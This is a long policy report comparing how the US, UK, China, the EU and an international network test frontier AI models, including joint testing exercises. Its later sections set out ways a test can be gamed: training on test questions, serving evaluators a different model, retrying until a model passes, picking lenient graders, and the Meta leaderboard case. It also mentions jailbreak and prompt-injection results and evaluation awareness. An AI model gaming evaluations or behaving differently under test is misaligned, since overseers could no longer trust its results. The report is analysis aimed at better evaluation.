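The American government has two sets of tests. A small centre in the Commerce Department runs the unclassified ones. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

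NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists the centre's priorities as demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines models from rival countries for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It must also protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Other governments may hesitate to rely on results from a tester with those commercial duties, however good its technical work is.

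The second set of tests comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which is mainly about cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also set the threshold for "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they and the government choose together. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

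CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the arrangement as a preview before models reach the public. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than the press coverage suggests, but only if the developer agrees.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but did not describe its contents. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Stan (2026) reports that the large companies had read it but most developers of open-source models had not (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A coalition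 of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. Developers cannot train on a test they have not seen, and publishing a detailed test of hacking skills might teach people to hack. Neither reason explains why the procedure has to be secret too. A small developer cannot prepare for a review if it does not know which models the review covers, while its larger competitors do know.

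In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, instead criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that nobody outside can catch a mistake. The group proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

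Critics also doubt CAISI's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

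The centre's other problems are easier to confirm. A director hired in April left within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

State laws require developers to disclose safety information but don't require a particular evaluation score. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Developers can break these laws by failing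 to publish or by making false statements.

### The United Kingdom: expertise without legal powers

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when it put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute is part of a government department and employs its own researchers. The chairs of the European Commission's drafting group recommended its recruitment as a model for Brussels, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often before they release a model.

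Its researchers test whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they could act on their own beyond human control. They also test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. By the end of 2025 they had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, though some newer models took much longer.

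The institute has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other testers can use the same tools. It keeps many of its own test questions private. It reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them, but does not certify any model as safe and cannot stop a release.

The British institute's early access to models depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to the models it most wants to test, and it would have no legal way to demand it.

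### China: question banks and pass rates

China regulates public AI services regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out how to do this. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same main numbers (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

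Both documents list 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or violence. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. None is specifically about biological weapons or malware. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to those dangers, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for them.

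For the main test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. People check one sample and software checks another. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so filtering the answers afterwards should not improve the result.

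Two further tests measure whether the model refuses too little or too much. One uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the other uses at least 500 that it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse everything that sounds political, which would be the easiest form of test-specific tuning.

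The weak point is that providers write the questions. The bank for the main test needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The provider can choose the other 870 freely and can make them easy. The pass rates are also averages over all the risks. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to every question on one political risk and handles everything else perfectly. If the banks contain only the minimum number of questions on that risk, the model would score about 97.5 per cent on the main test and refuse about 96 per cent of the questions it should refuse, so it would normally pass both tests.

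The 2025 standard also suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the rules for building China's official question banks do not require providers to leave out questions they have trained on. Providers should update these banks at least once a month, which limits the overlap with training questions if the new ones are really different. The EU's Code, by contrast, treats keeping test data out of training as evidence of a valid evaluation.

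The numbers are less binding than they look. The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended. The 90 per cent rate is in its main text, but the question counts, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". Under the 2024 document, providers could assess themselves or hire a third party, and at least three responsible managers had to sign an in-house report. A provider that missed a requirement could explain why and how it planned to comply, and its overall result was then "partially met". The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

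The assessment still matters to providers, because they need the filing to offer such a service lawfully. According to press reports, officials have also asked models their own questions before accepting a filing. Providers may know the categories in advance, but not those questions.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

Of South Korea, Japan and Singapore, South Korea has the approach closest to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no fines, and its AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluation. Singapore offers free testing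 software and encourages companies to test finished applications, such as a bank's chatbot, as well as the models inside them. None of the three countries has published a score that a frontier model must reach.

### The main regimes compared

| | What do testers look for? | Who tests? | When? | What access? | Is the protocol public? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
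| **EU: AI Act and Code** | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can test too | Before sale and after major changes | Should include the version with the fewest safeguards | General rules are public; developers choose the tests | The developer must hold the model back if the risk fails its own criteria; breaches of the Act can bring fines or withdrawal |
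| **US: CAISSI** | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign influence in rival countries' models | The government centre | Before or after release | Depends on voluntary agreements | In part | No automatic legal consequence |
| **US: Order 14409** | Hacking ability | Government agencies; the NSA director decides | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, under confidentiality terms | No | The model becomes a "covered frontier model" |
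| **UK: AI Security Institute** | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, strength of safeguards | The institute | Often before release | Depends on voluntary agreements | Software is public; many questions are private | No automatic legal consequence |
| **China: filing rules and GB/T 45654-2025** | Political and other forbidden content, discrimination, wrongful refusals | The provider or a third party; officials may add questions | Before public launch and after important updates | The model's unprocessed output | Yes, except for the questions | The provider may be unable to complete its filing |

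### Different aims, or different ways of measuring the same thing?

National tests differ most in their aims. China's standard mostly covers what a service tells the public, including about politics. American and British testers focus more on whether a model would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The EU shares that concern, but its definition of systemic risk also includes threats to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Better measurement would not remove these differences in aims.

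National tests sometimes have conflicting aims. Under the Chinese standard, content that harms the national image is a failure. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it counted how often they repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and treated a high number as a fault. On some political questions, an answer that satisfies one tester will therefore count against the model with the other. This gives a developer that wants to do well in both countries a reason to configure its model differently for each. Doing so would not necessarily be deceptive, because each government would be getting the behaviour it asked for.

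The EU, the United States and the UK have the same aim when they test whether a model can hack, so their tests differ mostly in method. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, while the British institute used 47, including 32 it had developed privately, so the two success rates were not directly comparable.

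Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. One tester could honestly report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent. The ten-attempt figure is more useful for judging the risk from a criminal who can easily try again, and the single-attempt figure for one who would be caught after the first failure.

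Safeguards can change the result even more. A model that refuses to write malware may score close to zero on a hacking test but highly once its refusals are removed. The first result indicates what an ordinary user could do with the model, and the second what someone could do after finding a jailbreak or stealing the model. The EU's Code requires both, since developers must also test how well their safeguards withstand attack. American and British testers get whatever the developer agrees to provide.

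The time allowed differs less than it appears to in the legal texts. The American maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the suggested European minimum. But the American order provides that period for government access to the model, which may serve other purposes, and does not reserve any of it for testing.

### Who has a reason to tune?

A developer gains from tuning a model to a specific test only if the test result has consequences. On paper, China gives the clearest incentive, with published pass rates and a filing that providers need before launch. The incentive is stronger where officials ask questions the provider has not seen than where the provider writes its own, because a provider that writes its own can choose easier questions instead of tuning the model.

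The American order also sets a threshold, but it is classified, and developers may still sell a model that crosses it. A developer might want a low score to avoid the review and the delay. It might also welcome the designation, which would mark its model as one of the most capable in the world and bring early customers among the trusted partners. Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. If companies come to believe they need the government's goodwill to release a model, they will have much more reason to care about the score than the order itself gives them.

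CAISSI and the British institute set no pass mark, but a damaging report could still drive away a developer's customers or delay a release. The American television makers were in a similar position, because much of the value of a low energy figure lay in how it looked to buyers. CAISSI can put little of this pressure on developers while it keeps its reports private.

In the EU, developers have promised not to release models they find too risky by their own criteria, and the Commission can fine companies that neglect their duties under the Act. But developers could choose lenient criteria, just as phone makers once chose their own test distance. They could set the risk tiers so high that no model of the next few years would reach them. The Code makes this harder, because developers have to justify their tiers in writing and the AI Office can question them. How much harder depends on whether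 the Office has enough specialists to recognize tiers that are too lenient.

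## How far have governments agreed on common methods for testing AI?

Nine countries and the EU have begun to agree on how to run AI evaluations and what to record about them. They have not agreed on what score is acceptable, and none has promised to accept another's results. Their joint exercises show that testers can get very different results from the same model.

### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. According to NIST's launch fact sheet, the network's founding aim was to build the scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". The members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI.

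In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. By then it had run three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Led by** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking |
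| **Tasks** | School maths, reading comprehension, exam questions | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards | Tasks for AI agents |
| **Languages** | 14, in the exam questions only | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

All three were meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge the models. None covered help with biological weapons.

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same school maths problems. All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

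The teams compared their code and transcripts and found two causes. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. The share of its answers counted as wrong fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so more than 60 per cent of the apparent mistakes came from the test set-up.

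On a reading test, the teams' scores still differed after debugging. The model answered questions about a passage, and some questions had no answer, so the test also measured how often the model made one up. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the US team, which told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. It scored 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which gave it four examples and basic instructions, and 73.3 for the British team, which gave it basic instructions and no examples.

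None of these teams made a mistake. The American figure better reflects what the model can do with skilled help, and the British figure what it does for someone who simply asks. But if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. The teams suggested reporting the range of scores across prompting methods. This would be more informative than a single number, but a regulator with a pass mark would still have to choose which score counts.

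### What gets lost in translation

For the second exercise, the institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated them into nine languages. An AI model graded the answers from the two models being tested, and then people who knew the language graded them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders accepted, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in the other languages than in English.

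The gap was much larger for prompt injection, in which a user writes text meant to override the model's instructions. In Japan's own tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A government that tested only in English would have badly underestimated the risk to Japanese users.

Some differences came from the translation rather than the model. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, so the request sounded more innocent. National law also changed what counted as harmful. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's graders pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a helpful answer would have been legal. Even an accurately translated test can therefore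 measure something different in another country, and adapting the test to each country makes the scores harder to compare.

### Who marks the answers?

The automated grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automated grader tended to pass these answers because of the warning, while the human graders looked at the rest of the answer.

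Japan's institute published a detailed count for 400 answers from one of the models. The software found 41 unacceptable, while the human graders found those 41 and another 40. The software counted 67 answers as refusals, and the human graders counted 152. For a rule like China's, which requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of certain questions, the choice of grader could matter more than the model's behaviour. The true disagreement may be larger, because the human graders could see the software's verdict before giving their own.

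Human graders sometimes disagreed. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, one model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer too vague to be useful to a wrongdoer, while the French grader thought it detailed enough to help. Such cases were a minority, since more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had answered differently.

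### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. In the part on fraud and data leaks, each agent was given 156 tasks per language. Some were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of roughly 33 to 57 per cent for one model and 14 to 35 per cent for the other, depending on the language.

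These figures measure competence as well as safety. An agent given a harmful task passed only if it refused outright. In one group of harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it could not work the tools, and in English about 30 per cent of attempts at harmless tasks broke down. An incompetent agent could therefore score as badly as a dangerous one, and a developer could raise an agent's score by making it more competent without making it any more careful.

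Grading was harder than in the earlier exercise. The two automated graders disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, while the automated graders sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. People also disagreed about the tasks themselves, for example whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

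In the hacking tests, teams from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on two public sets of puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any setting. With standard instructions, the stronger model solved about 68 per cent of one set, Intercode, and about 11 per cent of the other, Cybench. Two governments could therefore test the same model's hacking ability and honestly publish very different results.

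Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on the results. Doubling the amount of text the agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the stronger model's average score on Intercode by about 39 per cent but hardly changed the weaker model's. If these findings hold more widely, governments could leave some settings to each tester and concentrate on the few that change results. But neither model was very good at the harder puzzles, and UK AISI warns that a low text limit could hide the abilities of a stronger model.

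The results also depended heavily on chance. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode puzzles, the weaker model had a mix of successes and failures on 45 puzzles, and the stronger model on 39. A tester who allowed one attempt could have recorded either a success or a failure for about half the puzzles. Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40 per cent of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the stronger model's.

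### Who ran the tests?

Only the first exercise published scores that three institutes had produced separately for the same test. In the second, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan each repeated the tests in one language with a slightly different computing setup. In the third, the teams divided most of the work. The later exercises therefore show which choices affect a score, but they are weak evidence that institutes working alone would now reach the same score.

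Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, and Canada translated and graded, but there is no record of either running a model in any of the three. The researchers could not tell whether this was by choice. The automated graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools. A common test built this way could be more accurate in some countries than in others.

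The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that the US government's centre had written. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

The network then turned to written guidance, and in February 2026 it listed eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, and whether to test a model at its best or as people ordinarily use it. They should check the results for faults and state how uncertain the results are. They should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in plain language. They should also consider how a model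 performs in different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, so the questions members left open are more revealing. Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much of a method to publish when the details might help an attacker. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not know how best to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Neither the agreed points nor the open questions cover what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

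Three members of the network have since offered their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons. France's institute advises evaluators to begin with cheap tests and to ask first which decision the result could change. Singapore's explains how to test whole products. These are the individual institutes' views, not the network's.

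### The first common guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and let software grade the answers. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendencies, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search), and how to interpret the results.

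The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out much of what governments most want to know about frontier models, such as whether a jailbreak works or whether a model would escape human control.

The network's most useful advice is that evaluators should not report scores on the same questions they used to tune their own methods. To find out what a model can do, evaluators try different instructions and settings, and some will suit particular questions by chance. A score on those same questions will be too high, and more so for a team that spent longer trying. The network therefore tells evaluators to use a handful of questions to get to know the model, 70 to 80 per cent to refine the method, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only once, for the reported score. This should make results from two countries easier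 to compare, because neither team gets credit for improvements that work only on the questions it practised with.

Reserving only some of the questions for the final score makes that score less precise. Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions and reserves 50. If the model gets half of those right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for all 200. The smaller test could not reliably detect the nine-point gap between the American and British reading scores. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can reserve plenty for the final score.

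Separate sets do not help if the developer trained the model on the questions, a problem known as contamination. To prevent this, the network recommends keeping questions or answers private. But two governments with different private questions cannot compare their scores directly, and outsiders cannot check either test. Members could share their private questions, though a leak becomes more likely with each additional government that has them.

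The network also tells evaluators to report any sign of evaluation awareness, such as a model remarking that it seems to be in a test, and to discuss how it might affect the result. In the third exercise, one agent created a fake identity while noting that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. If two countries get different scores, these reports may show that one test looked more artificial, but not how the model would otherwise have behaved. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

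Two institutes that followed all this advice could still get different scores, because the network says evaluators may adapt the instructions to each model when they want to see its best performance, though they should always grade answers by the same criteria. They must then record what they did, including the model version, the company hosting it, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. Those records would have explained most of the differences in the 2024 exercise without weeks of joint debugging.

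Evaluators are advised to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, because a badly hosted model may perform worse than it should. This catches real faults, but it could also make the evaluation less independent. If evaluators look for faults only when their score disagrees with the developer's, their corrections will tend to move their score towards the developer's.

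### Common methods without common decisions

Members now share a vocabulary, including definitions of elicitation and automated grading, and broadly agree on what a good report contains. They also share software. The first exercise used both the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which can run many of the same public tests. All of this makes it easier for a regulator in Tokyo to understand a result from London.

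The regulator in Tokyo can still ignore that result, whereas OECD members must accept one another's data on chemicals. The network's document is closer to the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice than to its test guidelines, since it covers how evaluators should work and keep records but does not specify which test to run. Nobody inspects the evaluators, and no member has to follow the document. Each government also sets its own thresholds, if it has any, and reaches its own verdicts.

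Governments have no detailed common test for any dangerous ability and no way to check that a foreign institute ran its test properly. These gaps are more serious than the lack of common limits, which are not essential, since the OECD system works without them.

### Sharper science or a retreat from safety?

Officially, the network changed its name because measurement must keep pace with the technology. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called trust "a necessity" and described it as the network's purpose. The joint exercises support the focus on measurement, because three well-funded institutes could not agree on a school maths score until they had read each other's code. A common limit on dangerous abilities would therefore have meant little. A technical programme may also survive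 changes of government better than a political one.

The less charitable view is that the word "safety" disappeared because it had gone out of fashion. The British and American institutes had already dropped it from their own names in 2025. The network's recent documents often mention "trusted adoption", and its first guidance omits safeguards and dangerous tendencies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and does not include reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

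The network's new name is weak evidence of a narrower ambition, because the British institute was also renamed and still tests models for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The network's output is better evidence, and so far it is consistent with a narrower ambition. The network may cover the missing subjects later, and it has said that its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Guidance on testing safeguards would be a stronger answer to the critics, because a low score on those tests embarrasses a developer most directly.

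### Formal standards and China

Formal standards bodies have made less progress on frontier models. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC have a joint committee on AI that includes American and Chinese bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A company can earn a certificate without its model reaching any particular score. A 2022 specification covers how to measure the accuracy of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, which is much simpler than finding out whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

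The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, mostly for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software. The Act also allows for standards on general-purpose models. Until those exist, developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which lets them choose the tests.

China takes part in ISO and IEC work but is not a member of the network, so it deals with Washington mainly through diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two governments can warn each other about incidents without a common test, but to enforce a shared limit on what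 models may do, they would first have to agree on how to test models against it.

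## Can an AI model be tuned to one regulator's test, and has it happened?

Developers can tune an AI model to a particular test, and Meta has done so for a popular leaderboard. There is also strong evidence that some models have learned the questions in public tests. But there is no published case of a developer tuning a model to a government's safety test. Models can also behave differently in tests without anyone designing them to, which complicates the comparison with cars and phones.

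### Routes open to a developer

The simplest way to tune a model to a regulator's test is to train it on the test itself. Copies of public test questions spread across the internet, so they can enter the training data by accident. A developer can also write thousands of similar questions in the same format and train the model on those. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test questions entering the training data and "benchmaxxing" for training towards a test without using its questions. Benchmaxxing is harder to condemn, because practice on similar problems may teach a real skill. If small changes to the questions cause a sharp drop in the score, the model has probably learned the test instead.

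A developer can also fit its safeguards to the topics and languages that a regulator tests, but such training may not carry over to other requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse certain requests in a psychologically informed way. It did well on the kinds of requests it was trained on, but in a different test it refused only 17 per cent of unsafe requests, down from 59 per cent before the training. Filters can have the same weakness. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found one that classified 91.0 per cent of published test prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of new ones, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

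Developers can also vary the model by country, with a filter or a different system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. This can be an open response to a local rule, like Apple's French update for the iPhone 12. It becomes test-specific tuning if the filter blocks the regulator's questions but little else. China's standard makes this harder by measuring the model's output before any filtering.

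The most blatant route is to give the evaluator a different model from the one users get. Testers usually reach an unreleased model through a connection the developer provides, so the developer can tell which requests are theirs. There are precedents in consumer electronics. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones whose software boosts performance during common speed tests. The tested and released models can also differ for innocent reasons, for example because the developer kept improving the model after testing.

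### Ten attempts at a 90 per cent pass mark

A developer can also repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose a regulator draws 1,000 questions at random and requires acceptable answers to 90 per cent of them, as China's standard does. A model that answers acceptably 88 per cent of the time will average 880 acceptable answers, 20 too few. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10 questions. It must score about two standard deviations above its average to pass, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. If the developer may submit the same model ten times, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.97^10, or about a quarter, without the model becoming any safer.

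Retries mainly help models that narrowly miss the mark. A model that answers acceptably 85 per cent of the time would almost never pass, even in ten attempts. Scores would vary less if the question bank held only 2,000 questions and the model always answered each one the same way, because every sample would contain half the bank. The 88 per cent model would then pass about 0.4 per cent of the time, or 4 per cent with ten attempts.

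A developer can test several versions of a model and submit the best, instead of retesting one. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so each extra version adds less advantage than an unrelated model would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that choosing the best of 27 related versions can give the same advantage as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

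The regulator may never learn about the discarded versions. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied simpler predictive models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. A company can train many equally accurate models and keep the one that gives the result it wants. An auditor with that model's code and training data would still find nothing wrong, because the company did train it that way.

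A developer that grades its own test could also raise its score, without changing the model, by trying several graders and choosing a lenient one. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which three AI models graded the answers. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the result, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

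### The model that Meta sent to the leaderboard

The clearest case of tuning involves Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second. Users had liked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. The version that Meta released to the public did not write like that, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

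In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that when the operators ranked the public version, it came well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

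Meta had also tried many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) counted 27 on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. Companies did not have to publish every score, so they could release the version that did best. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

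Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is true, but a company that can pick its best result benefits from chance. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and said it disappears as new users vote. The critics' paper gives less consistent estimates. In one passage, a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Companies clearly did choose among private versions, but nobody has shown how much this changed the rankings.

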